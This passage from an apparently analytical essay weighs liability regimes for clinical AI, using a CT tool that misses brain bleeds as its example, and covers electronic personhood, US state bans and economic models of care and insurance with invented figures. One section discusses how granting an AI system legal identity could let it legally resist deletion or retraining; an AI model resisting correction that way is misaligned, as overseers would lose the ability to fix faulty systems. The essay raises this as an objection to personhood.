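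The AMA represents physicians, and its position benefits them because they would keep authority over AI and lose some of the liability. This is defensible when the fault lies in data or software that the physician could not inspect. It is harder to defend as a general rule, because a physician's power to override the AI is a reason to hold them responsible for not using it. Much would depend on the words "as intended". If the CT tool's instructions require radiologists to read every image independently, a radiologist who only glances at the scan has not used it as intended and would lose the protection. The developer writes those instructions and could require more care than any department can provide in practice.

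If Congress passed both the RISE Act and the AMA's shield, the patient with the missed bleed might be unable to sue either the developer or the radiologist. She would have a claim only if the hospital had been negligent or had required use of the tool. Compulsory insurance for the developer would not help her, because the developer would not be liable.

### What hospitals and device makers want

Hospitals also generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring AI's performance, Bettelheim reports, because the opacity of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. In April 2026 the American Hospital Association, quoted in another resolution to the AMA, supported keeping people in the decision loop for algorithms that may affect access to care or its delivery. It also asked for privacy and security standards for vendors, and standards that keep tools reliable after development.

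The hospitals' argument about opacity is strong when it concerns the model's inner workings, but weak when it concerns local performance. A developer in another state cannot see that the department's new scanner produces noisier images, or that night staff ignore the alerts. The hospital also holds the final diagnoses that anyone would need to check the tool against.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device manufacturers' trade group, has urged the agency to keep its current approach for devices with generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A simple measuring program probably needs less supervision than a tool that clears head scans. Even stricter FDA rules would leave gaps, because the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical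 device and does not regulate how physicians practise.

### The CT case with an answerable radiologist

In the missed bleed, this regime attributes the final decision to the radiologist because she signed the report. If the hospital employs her, the law will usually hold the hospital liable for her negligence too. She must explain the reading to the patient and perhaps to her professional body, while the hospital or an insurer will normally pay any damages. Whether this is fair depends on how much time she had and what she knew about the tool's weaknesses. If she had only seconds, whoever set the length of the queue should answer too, but a rule based on who signed may never hold that person accountable.

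The law rightly treats overruling the alert as the radiologist's decision, because she understood the warning and had the power to reject it. She is also the right person to explain that decision. But her mistake is not automatically negligent. A court would ask whether a competent radiologist could have mistaken the bright patch for a flaw in the image, and whether she should have ordered another scan to be sure.

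Under this regime, legislators can either forbid an autonomous CT reader, as the AMA's June policy implies they should, or make a named clinician answerable for the service as a whole. A chief radiologist could reasonably answer for choosing the scanners, testing the tool and checking samples of its reports, but she could not explain why it cleared a particular scan, because no human made that decision.

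## Legal personhood for AI in proposals and statutes

Legal personhood would let the law treat an autonomous CT reader as the decision-maker when it clears a scan. The patient could then sue the software itself, which would owe the damages.

### The capacities of a legal person

Legal personhood is a bundle of capacities that the law can grant separately. The most important here are owning assets, making contracts, suing and being sued, and bearing duties. A ten-year-old can own a house and may be liable for injuring someone, but cannot make most binding contracts and needs an adult to conduct a lawsuit.

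*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a legal person, so a statute that gave the CT tool a single duty to pay damages would make it one. Under the bundle theory, a legal person must hold enough of the typical rights and liabilities, so a tool with one duty might not qualify. Even if the tool were a legal person, the patient would gain nothing from the right to sue it if it had no assets.

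A company has all four capacities. Registration creates it and gives it a name and an address where claimants can serve papers. Its money is separate from its shareholders'. Directors and employees sign contracts for it, and courts can order it to pay when it breaches a duty. A company acts through people. When a hospital company reads a scan, a radiologist has looked at the images and the law attributes her reading to the company.

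Most companies also have limited liability, which means that shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts. This rule is separate from legal personhood. A Scottish partnership, for example, is a legal person, but its partners remain liable for its debts. A legislator could therefore make an AI system a legal person and still leave its owners liable.

An electronic person would need substitutes for what people and registration provide for a company. It would need assets or insurance, because software earns no money of its own. It would also need a human representative to accept the patient's claim, instruct lawyers and hand over the tool's logs. The representative would have some control over the tool if allowed to suspend it, but not if limited to handling lawsuits.

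Registering an AI system as a legal person would be harder than registering a company. The developer may have sold the CT tool to a hundred hospitals and may replace the model every month. A legislator would have to decide whether the legal person is the whole product line, the copy in one hospital or the version that read this scan. If all the copies were one person, a single fund would have to meet every claim after a bad update, whereas separate persons for each hospital's copy would have smaller funds, which a claim for one serious brain injury might exhaust.

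### Paragraph 59(f) of the 2017 resolution

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study several options, including the best-known proposal for AI personhood. Under paragraph 59(f), at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could, in the long run, become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

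The paragraph mentions a duty to repair damage but no rights. A robot can pay for damage only if it has money, so the option depended on the compensation fund and the register that Parliament listed alongside it. Parliament asked for a study of the option and attached no draft law.

Other parts of the resolution favoured human responsibility over electronic personhood. Paragraph 56 placed responsibility with a human and not a robot, "at least at the present stage", and said that the more a robot can learn and act by itself, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. Under paragraph 59(f), by contrast, the most autonomous robots would be the first to bear responsibility themselves. For surgical robots, Parliament wanted human surgeons to keep making the initial treatment plan and the final decision to carry it out. The resolution therefore did not propose that a machine should answer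 for medical treatment instead of a doctor.

### The open letter and Parliament's change of position

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law, medicine and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by robots.

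The letter also argued that none of the existing legal models would fit. A robot with the legal status of a human being would hold human rights such as dignity and citizenship. A company needs human beings to represent and direct it, and so, ultimately, does a trust, in which one party manages property for another. The argument about companies is weaker than the others, because a statute could require every electronic person to have a human representative. But that requirement would undermine the case for the new status, since a patient might as well sue the people the representative speaks for.

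The Commission's expert group reached a similar conclusion in its 2019 report, which recommended operator liability. It found no need for legal personality, because people or existing organisations are responsible for the risks behind almost all harm from autonomous technology. Where no one is responsible for those risks, the group preferred to place new duties on people and organisations rather than create a new kind of legal person. It also warned that a liable system would need its own assets to pay compensation, and that those assets would in practice cap what claimants could recover. Claimants would then try to recover from the people behind the system, as creditors of an insolvent company do.

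In October 2020 the European Parliament changed its position. In the resolution containing its draft rules on operator liability, it said AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the 2017 passage on legal personality a "much-quoted and much-criticised plea" and considers the 2020 proposal much more mature. The EU has not enacted any form of AI personhood. In 2025 the Law Commission raised the possibility for England and Wales without recommending it.

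### The case for treating software as a person

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, the person who manages property for someone else's benefit. In his thought experiment, a program first advises a human trustee, then improves until the human routinely follows its advice. Eventually, the person setting up the trust sees no reason to pay for a human trustee. The radiologist who signs whatever the CT tool produces is in much the same position as the trustee who routinely follows the program's advice, so Solum's question applies to her too. If she adds nothing to the decision, her name on the report may only hide who or what is making it.

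Solum considered two main objections to a program serving as trustee. The first was that it could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and he replied that it could carry insurance. The second was that it lacks the judgement to depart from its instructions when circumstances change. This objection is harder to answer, because a trustee may have to weigh moral claims or respond to events that nobody planned for. Software that reads CT scans has a narrower task, but it can also be given a scan from a patient unlike any in its training data.

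Gunther Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood?*, rejected full personhood for software agents and proposed a limited legal status that matches what they do. For example, an agent could make contracts on behalf of a person or company without owning property. For injuries, Teubner would make whoever uses the agent liable for its wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The law would first have to recognise that software can make a wrongful decision. In the missed-bleed case, the patient could compare the tool's reading with a competent reader's, and the hospital would pay if the tool's fell short, even if nobody there had been careless.

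Teubner's proposal increases the liability of the organisation behind the software, so it avoids much of the criticism of electronic persons. But the 2019 expert group reached nearly the same result by treating the software as the functional equivalent of a human assistant, without giving it any legal status. A court can apply the standard it needs for the tool's output without calling the tool an actor.

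The main proposal from medicine is *Hey Watson – Can I Sue You for Malpractice?* (2018) by Jason Chung and Amanda Zink, about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Chung and Zink argued that product liability was a poor fit for such a system. They proposed a special legal status, close to personhood, under which the law would treat it somewhat like a medical student. A student can contribute to a diagnosis and make mistakes, but works under physicians who remain responsible for the patient.

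The comparison suggests a useful way to supervise the CT tool. A teaching hospital tests what students know, limits what they may do and relaxes those limits as they improve. It could do the same with the tool by first using it only on scans that a radiologist had already read. However, a supervisor can ask a student why she thinks a scan is clear, and may learn that she never looked at the back of the skull. The CT tool may give no such explanation. The hospital's rules and the doctors' duties also provide the supervision, and they would work equally well if the law still treated Watson as a product. And because the supervising physician answers for the student, the proposal could leave the radiologist with more liability than she has now.

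Another argument for legal personhood is that it gives the claimant a single defendant. David Vladeck, who proposed common enterprise liability for driverless cars, also considered making the car a legal person with a duty to carry insurance. If a clinical tool had the same status, the patient with the missed bleed could sue it without first finding out whether the developer, the hospital or a supplier of training data had caused the error. Joint liability of the developer and the hospital would also spare her that inquiry, and she could collect from two organisations with money.

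In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a set of separable rights and responsibilities that societies can assign to solve particular problems, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. One use is to create a target for sanctions when software makes agreements with other parties. This is most persuasive for an agent that runs on the internet with no identifiable owner. A hospital's CT tool, by contrast, has a developer, a buyer and a contract between them, so a patient usually has an organisation to sue.

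### Empty defendants and shielded owners

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objections in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that the law could make an AI system a legal person, since it has done so for companies, but argue that it should not. People could use an electronic person to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. Someone injured by the system might also win in court but be unable to collect any damages.

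A similar problem arose in 1985, when the International Tin Council, an organisation through which governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states. In 1989 Britain's House of Lords held that, under English law, the states did not owe the council's debts, even though they had created it and paid for its operations, because it was a separate legal person.

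Punishment is another difficulty. Damages influence a company because its managers and shareholders dislike losing money and can change what the company does. The CT tool has no such motive, so an order against it affects its later behaviour only if a human who bears the cost decides to retrain it. If the tool is an electronic person with its own fund, that human may no longer bear the cost.

Personhood could also strengthen the developer's and hospital's defences. The developer of the CT tool can already argue that the radiologist's signature broke the chain of causation. If the tool were a legal person, the developer could also argue that the tool's own decision came between the programming and the injury. The hospital could make the same argument about its choice of the tool.

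The usual reply is that a statute can prevent these results by setting conditions. It could require an electronic person to have a minimum amount of capital before it starts work and insurance above that amount, and require its owners to replace money that the fund pays out. In cases of abuse, courts could also disregard the separate person and hold its owners liable, which company lawyers call piercing the veil. A legislature could go further and adopt the Scottish rule, under which the owners always remain liable.

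High enough capital requirements would solve the problem of a defendant with no assets. Suppose that a faulty update to the CT tool injured fifty patients and each needed €2 million, the ceiling for death or injury in Parliament's 2020 draft. The fund would need €100 million. Few developers could set that much aside, so most would buy insurance instead, which they can also buy to cover their own liability. If the owners also remain liable, the patient has the same protection as under strict liability with compulsory insurance, plus an extra defendant. If the owners are not liable, the size of the fund limits her compensation. Economists have also modelled how such a limit may weaken the owners' reasons to take care.

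The fund would also have to outlast the business that created it. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022. If Watson for Oncology had been a legal person, somebody would still have had to keep its records, pay its premiums and answer claims from earlier patients.

A ban on AI personhood would not eliminate defendants who cannot pay damages, because ordinary company law can already produce them. A developer may put the CT tool into a subsidiary with few assets, and courts hold the parent company liable only in exceptional cases. Some scholars also think that software can run a company. Shawn Bayern has argued that flexible American LLC statutes would let a founder write an agreement that puts a program in charge and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this reading of the statutes. Compulsory insurance is the practical remedy for a thinly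 funded company, whether a person or a program runs it.

### Whether people can control a legal person

Another objection is that legal personhood could limit people's control over an AI system. A hospital can now delete the CT tool, retrain it or return it to the supplier. If the tool had rights, it might have a legal claim against some of these actions. How serious this objection is depends on the kind of personhood granted.

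Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional legal personhood from legal identity. Companies have fictional personhood. The law creates them for practical purposes, decides which rights they hold and can dissolve them. Humans have legal identity, which the law recognises because of what they are. Legal identity brings rights that a state cannot withdraw for convenience, including life, due process and freedom from slavery.

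On this account, fictional personhood always depends on people. When a legislature makes a river a legal person, it gives certain people the power and duty to speak for the river. A fictional person for the CT tool would likewise be an arrangement among people such as the developer, the hospital and a representative. They could still switch off the tool, just as a company's owners can close the company. The objection about control is therefore a weak one against this type of electronic person.

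Legal identity would differ in giving the system rights of its own. A hospital could not own a CT tool that had a right to freedom from slavery, and deleting a faulty version might violate its right to life. Radiologists would also need its cooperation, or at least have to follow a fair procedure, before retraining it. This conflicts with the requirement that a medical system respond to human reasons, since the system's own interests could legally prevail over a decision to correct it.

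Alexander and colleagues would continue to classify current AI systems as objects. They tentatively favour legal identity only for a restricted class of hypothetical systems with sufficiently human-like abilities. Their standard is whether the law stays coherent, and they expect contradictions if people one day want to marry a humanlike robot or leave it an inheritance while the law still treats it as property. Software that reads CT scans does not raise this problem.

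They also reject the idea that a legislature could start with corporate-style status and upgrade it later, because the two kinds of personhood have different foundations. A statute that made the CT tool a fictional person would therefore not imply that it deserved human rights. People may still confuse the two in public debate, and a campaigner could cite the first electronic person as a precedent.

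Alexander and colleagues think accident law can cope with current AI. It already has strict liability, shared liability and employers' liability for cases in which fault is hard to locate. These doctrines may produce awkward results, but the policy problem is how to protect people from injury without blocking useful technology. Alexander and colleagues do not find it obvious that making the software a legal subject would help with that.

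Pope Leo XIV has made a moral version of the objection. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026) reports that he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His warning applies to the missed bleed, because a hospital that could blame an electronic person would have less reason to examine its own staffing. It applies less well to Teubner's version, in which the hospital pays for the tool's mistakes.

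### American states that bar AI personhood

Several American states have legislated against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported that at least nine states had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, but these laws differ in their effects.

| State and measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
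| Idaho, 2022 statute | Bars the grant of personhood to AI | In force |
| North Dakota, 2023 statute | Defines "person" for interpreting state law, without a ban on granting personhood | In force |
| Utah, 2024 statute | Bars public bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood | In force since 1 May 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee, 2026 statute | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in the state code | In force since 23 April 2026 |
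| Oklahoma, House Bill 3546 | Would have barred AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | Would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar their personhood | Pending in June 2026; lapses at the end of the year unless it passes |

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. It preserves the status of companies and other organisations that Idaho recognised before July 2022. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has a longer list that includes weather and astronomical objects. It also prevents AI from having the kind of legal status that companies have, because the code defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or any other kind of person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, calls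 the Utah law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed in a Utah court.

North Dakota legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, as Liebman points out, although the state is often grouped with these two. Tennessee legislators also narrowed their bill. As introduced, it would have excluded AI from terms such as "life" and "natural person" as well, but the summary of the enacted version in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* mentions only "person". The law firm Orrick gives 23 April 2026 as the Tennessee law's effective date.

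The Regulatory Review also listed bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending in late June 2026. All three states had already ended their regular legislative sessions, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

#### What the sponsors wanted

Clinical AI played little part in these debates. Liebman reports that the sponsor of Idaho's bill warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites examples of robots serving as chief executives and chatbots standing as election candidates.

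Some sponsors did have accountability in mind. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor as wanting to stop people from using AI to avoid accountability. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes an email in which Idaho's sponsor gave individual accountability as one reason for the bill. Fox News reported that the aim in Ohio was to keep humans firmly in control of machines.

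A bar on personhood prevents people from avoiding accountability by naming the software as the responsible party, but it does not identify which human is responsible. The patient with the missed bleed would face the same dispute among the developer, the hospital and the radiologist in Utah as in a state without such a law. Ohio's bill would address this by making owners or users responsible for harm that an AI system causes, according to LegiPlex's *Ohio House Bill HB469*. The hospital might count as the owner, but the radiologist might count as a user, which could make her a liability sink.

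A second bill from Oklahoma's sponsor would have done more for human control by requiring human oversight when state agencies use AI in high-risk decisions. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that this bill also passed the House but went no further.

The Regulatory Review criticises the state laws because none has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have required legislators to reauthorise the ban after ten years. This is a reasonable safeguard where a law makes claims about consciousness. But consciousness matters mainly to legal identity. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they have feelings, so knowing whether the CT tool was conscious would not settle whether a corporate-style status would help pay its victims.

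### California's rule on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses blame for harm involving AI but not legal personhood. When a claimant alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it, the defendant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the CT case, the developer therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that the model taught itself to ignore thin bleeds, and the hospital cannot argue that the tool made the decision alone. Both can still present other evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of other people. The developer could argue, for example, that a careful radiologist would have seen the blood, and the radiologist could show that she acted with reasonable care.

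The rule does not create strict liability, and a patient must still establish a claim under existing law. Nor does it rank defendants by how much control they had. A radiologist "uses" the tool as much as the hospital does, so the rule bars the same defense for both. But it keeps the court focused on what people did before and after the software produced its result. In that respect it does more for accountability than the personhood bans in Idaho and Utah, neither of which specifies what a human defendant may argue.

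### The CT case with an electronic person

If a legislature made the CT tool an electronic person with a fund and a representative, the patient in the missed-bleed case would sue the tool. The court would have to decide how well such a tool should read a scan, perhaps by comparing it with a competent radiologist or with competing software. If the tool fell short, its fund would pay. The patient could also sue the radiologist for negligence, and the representative would probably want the radiologist to share the cost. If the fund were too small and the owners had limited liability, the patient would bear the rest of the loss.

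In the case of the overruled alert, the tool worked correctly and is not liable, so the patient must sue the radiologist or the hospital, as she would if the tool were a product. A legislator could also impose a duty on the tool to alert a second doctor when a radiologist dismisses a bleed. But a computer program can do this only if an engineer has built the function and a hospital has assigned somebody to receive the alert. Product rules could require the developer and the hospital to take those steps.

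Legal personhood differs sharply from the other regimes on the question of who acted. Under strict liability, compulsory insurance and an accountable human in the loop, the software is a thing that people made and used, and its output is an event for which one of them may have to answer. Under personhood, the output is the software's own act, so the software can breach a duty of its own and its conduct can count as an independent cause of the injury.

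An electronic person would also act differently from a company. A court can normally identify the employee or director who made a company's decision and ask what that person knew. When the electronic person clears the scan, there may be no human who made a decision about this patient. The engineers, the buyer and the manager who set the staffing all contributed, but a court would no longer need to look for them to attribute the result.

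The law would therefore attribute the action to the tool and divide the duty to answer for it. The fund would pay, and the representative could explain how the tool works, although they might have had no part in designing or choosing it. Tracing requires that an action lead back to someone who understands the system and their own role. This condition would be met only if the statute also gave somebody that knowledge and responsibility.

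A carefully written statute creating an electronic person for clinical AI could require a separate registration for each version, complete logs, and a representative with medical and technical training who could suspend the tool. It could also stop the tool automatically when its fund fell below a set amount, which would take a dangerous version out of use even if its owner wanted to keep selling it. Such an electronic person would be under better human control than many AI products in hospitals today. But all of the improvement would come from the registration, the logs and the power to suspend, which a legislature could impose directly on the developer and the hospital.

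Personhood might help when no organisation is left to regulate. If the developer of the CT tool became insolvent while hospitals were still using its software, an electronic person would continue to exist, with money for patients and a representative who knew the product. A trust or a compensation fund could serve the same purpose without making the software a legal person. For an autonomous CT reader, the representative could tell the family which version had cleared the scan and how often it missed bleeds, but so could a chief radiologist with access to the hospital's records.

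## What economic models predict about care, use and price

Economists compare liability rules by asking how people would respond to the costs each rule puts on them. Their models are simple, but they separate how carefully people act from how often they do the risky thing, two effects often treated as one in legal arguments.

### The accident model

Shavell (2005) sets out the standard model in *Liability for Accidents*. Someone who may injure others spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra euro reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. The social aim is to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At the best level of care, x*, one more euro spent on care would prevent one euro of expected harm.

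Injurers choose x* under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the care and for all the harm, so their costs are lowest at x*. Under negligence, the court sets the standard of care at x*. An injurer who spends less is liable for the harm and gains nothing by spending more, so x* is again the cheapest choice.

Under strict liability, a court needs to know only the size of the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine the best level of care and what the defendant actually did, so the negligence standard leaves out precautions that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and in radiology it might be how attentively somebody looks at a scan.

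### An invented example: ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI tool to read CT scans, and each reads 10,000 scans a year. At each hospital, the AI misses 20 bleeds a year. A second reading by a radiologist costs the hospital €200,000 a year and catches 12 of them. Each bleed that is still missed causes €100,000 of harm. The manufacturer could halve the AI's misses at all ten hospitals for €500,000 a year. These numbers are invented.

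| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Uncaught harm | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €20 million | €20 million |
| Second reading only | €2 million | €8 million | €10 million |
| Better model only | €0.5 million | €10 million | €10.5 million |
| Both | €2.5 million | €4 million | €6.5 million |

The best outcome is to have both, but under clinician negligence only the second reading happens. A court would expect this reading, which costs a hospital €200,000 and prevents €1.2 million of harm. The hospital pays for it because it is normally liable for its radiologists' negligence. If only the radiologist were liable, the threat of damages would fall on someone who cannot hire a second reader.

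Nobody pays for the better model. The manufacturer owes nothing, so spending €500,000 would save it nothing. The hospitals have no reason to pay either, because a hospital that provides the second reading is not liable for the eight bleeds that are still missed. The patients would gain €4 million a year from the better model, but they do not buy the software.

### Use and price

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by their effect on accident losses and on the benefits people get from risky activities. If someone engages in an activity z times, gets benefit b(z) and spends x on care each time, the net benefit to society is b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the injurer bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, and so chooses the socially optimal level of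 activity. Under negligence, someone who takes due care bears only the cost of that care and ignores the remaining expected harm, so they engage in the activity too often.

With the existing model, each scan in the example costs €20 for a second reading and leaves €80 of harm from missed bleeds. Suppose the hospital could extend the tool to another group of patients with the same risks, saving €50 of radiologists' time per scan, and that radiologists working alone would have found the missed bleeds. Under negligence, the hospital would extend the tool because it would save €50 and pay only €20. Under strict liability, it would pay the full €100, so it would leave those scans to its radiologists.

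Making the manufacturer strictly liable has a similar effect by raising the price. In a competitive market, firms charge what a product costs them, including the damages they expect to pay. The tool's price would rise by about €80 a scan, or €40 if the manufacturer improved the model.

Less use is an improvement only if the alternative is safer. In Shavell's model, strict liability gives the right incentive when injurers pay for the harm their activity adds compared with not engaging in it. If radiologists working alone would have missed half of the bleeds an AI tool missed, a manufacturer that paid for all of those misses would pay for harm its tool did not add. The higher price could then lead hospitals to return to a method that is no safer, for which they would be liable only if somebody was careless.

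### When several parties can reduce the risk

The basic model has one injurer, but in the example the hospital controls the second reading and the manufacturer controls the software. If the law makes two independent parties strictly liable and splits the damages between them, preventing harm saves each party only its own share. Shavell shows that both then take too little care, unless they act together, as members of a common enterprise might.

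In this example, both parties will take their precautions under a fairly wide range of splits of the damages, because both precautions cost little relative to the harm they prevent. With the better model in place, the second reading prevents €600,000 of harm at each hospital, so a hospital will pay for it if its share of the damages is more than a third. The manufacturer will pay for the better model if its share is more than an eighth. A party that bears only part of the damages would not pay for a precaution that barely justifies its cost.

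If the manufacturer alone is strictly liable, it spends €500,000 on the better model because this saves it millions in damages. The hospitals owe nothing, so they have no financial reason to keep the second reader. The manufacturer could pay them €2 million a year to do so, which would save it €6 million in damages even with the better model. But it would have to check that radiologists read the scans instead of merely signing the reports. If it cannot, the second reading stops and the annual total is €10.5 million.

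Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule that would avoid this. Their model has a human operator, a victim and a manufacturer. The operator and the victim choose how careful and how active to be, and the manufacturer chooses how much to spend on research. Unlike ordinary care, research is durable, because once engineers have found a safer algorithm, it protects everyone who uses it. Guerra and colleagues also assume that better robots make human care less effective, since automation replaces human precautions instead of adding to them.

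Under a rule called manufacturer residual liability, a negligent operator pays for the harm. If neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. In the example, each hospital provides the second reading to avoid liability, and the manufacturer pays for the better model because it owes damages for everything the readers miss. The total falls to €6.5 million.

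Operators who face no liability after taking due care will still use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues answer that the manufacturer can measure use and charge for it. In the example, a fee of €40 a scan would cover the remaining damages, and hospitals would stop using the tool where it saved them less than it cost. A liable manufacturer can pass the cost of liability on to users through such fees, but Guerra and colleagues see no equally easy way for liable operators to pass it back to the manufacturer.

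The rule has two drawbacks for clinical AI. First, if a hospital drops the second reading, the manufacturer owes nothing for any of the AI's misses. Under the EU's new directive, by contrast, another party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Second, the manufacturer has a strong reason to collect evidence of the operator's negligence. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage because it encourages care, but when a radiologist has only seconds for each scan, the company with the best records also gains most from showing that she was careless. Their analysis excludes robots that no human operates, so it does not cover autonomous clinical AI.

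### Insurance and moral hazard

Now suppose that hospitals and the manufacturer remain liable under this rule but must insure themselves in full. What happens depends on the premium.

A flat premium stays the same whatever the customer does. A hospital that drops the second reading saves €200,000 and pays no more for its cover, and the manufacturer gains nothing from improving the model. This is moral hazard. Nobody pays for either precaution, patients suffer €20 million of harm a year, and insurers have to raise everyone's premiums to cover it.

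If premiums follow claims closely, a hospital that drops its second reader soon pays far more than €200,000 extra in premiums, so it keeps the reader. Halving the misses cuts the manufacturer's premium by about €4 million, so the manufacturer pays for the better model. Insurance then preserves the liability rule's incentives and spreads the cost of bad luck.

Real insurers are somewhere in between. In Shavell's analysis, an insurer that cannot observe care sells only partial cover, so customers still bear part of any loss. Suppose a hospital were strictly liable for every miss and had to pay the first €17,000 of each claim itself. With the existing model, the 12 claims that the second reading prevents would cost the hospital €204,000, just enough to justify the reading. Once the better model had halved the misses, the hospital would have to bear €34,000 of each claim to have the same incentive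 to keep the second reading.

Shavell concludes that requiring full liability insurance makes policyholders more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot, the requirement removes the share of the risk that kept policyholders careful. To pay patients in full while leaving hospitals some of the risk, a legislator could let the insurer compensate the patient and then recover a fixed amount from the hospital.

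### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability is also less effective when defendants' assets are worth less than the harm they may cause, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Someone with assets y, less than the harm h, minimises x + p(x)y and so takes too little care. They also engage in the risky activity too often and have less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages they could not have paid themselves.

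Suppose an electronic person's fund is limited to €1 million a year, while the hospitals remain liable for negligence and so keep the second reading. The remaining misses cause €8 million of harm, of which the fund pays €1 million and the patients bear €7 million. The better model would reduce the harm to €4 million, but the fund would still pay €1 million, so its owners would recover none of the €500,000 they spent on the model. In this example, the fund would need at least €4.5 million for the better model to pay for itself.

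The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary company with €1 million. Negligence is better at preserving the incentive to take care when assets are limited, because a party that takes due care escapes all liability. A hospital with only €300,000 to lose would still spend €200,000 to avoid being found negligent.

Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct regulation, liability for a second party who has some control over the first, and a tax equal to the expected harm. In his example, a firm with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. It could not pay the full damages, but it can pay a tax of $10,000. If someone measured the CT tool's miss rate, a regulator could use it to set a similar charge on the developer for each scan.

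The five regimes give these results in the example:

| Regime | Who pays for the second reading | Who pays for the better model | Who bears the uncaught harm | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician negligence | The hospitals | Nobody | Patients, €8 million | €10 million |
| Manufacturer strict liability | The manufacturer, if it can check the readings | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, €4 million | €6.5 million |
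| Insurance with flat premiums | Nobody | Nobody | Insurers, €20 million | €20 million |
| Insurance with premiums that follow claims | The hospitals | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's insurer, €4 million | €6.5 million |
| Electronic person with €1 million | The hospitals, under negligence law | Nobody | The fund, €1 million; patients, €7 million | €10 million |

### The 2025 model of explainability

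None of these calculations includes whether the radiologist can tell why the AI reached its result. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) models this by comparing two extremes, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that explains itself as well as a doctor would.

The Oracle is right with probability p. A doctor who disagrees with it when it is right bears the full liability, L. A doctor who agrees with it when it is wrong bears only part of L, because she can point out that the machine reached the same conclusion and may have been defective. If she bore half of L, agreeing would be safer whenever the Oracle was right more than a third of the time. Even if she bore nearly all of L, agreeing would be safer whenever it was right more than half the time. Wei and colleagues regard such strategic agreement as defensive medicine, since the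 doctor is protecting herself instead of using her judgement.

With the AI Colleague, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis bears the full liability, because the explanation should have revealed the mistake. She can agree every time or assess each result herself. The outcome depends on the AI's accuracy p, the quality of its explanations E and her own diligence k, with E and k running up to 1. Wei and colleagues assume that she detects a wrong result with probability kpE and wrongly rejects a correct one with probability (1 − k)(1 − pE). Assessing each case then lowers her liability if k is greater than

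(1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE].

With perfect explanations the threshold is 0.5, so even a moderately diligent doctor should think for herself. If the AI is right 70% of the time and its explanations are half as good as they could be, the threshold is about 0.81. At 95% accuracy, with explanations of the same quality, it rises to about 0.95. A more accurate AI therefore makes automatic agreement more attractive unless its explanations are excellent.

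The payoffs are hypothetical, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The doctor is assumed to care only about her own liability and to assess cases at no cost, whereas the second reading in the hospital example costs €20 a scan. The formula also implies that she detects no errors without an explanation, but a radiologist can check the CT tool's output against the image. The comparison is uneven too, because the doctor can only follow or reject the Oracle, but with the AI Colleague she may also examine the case.

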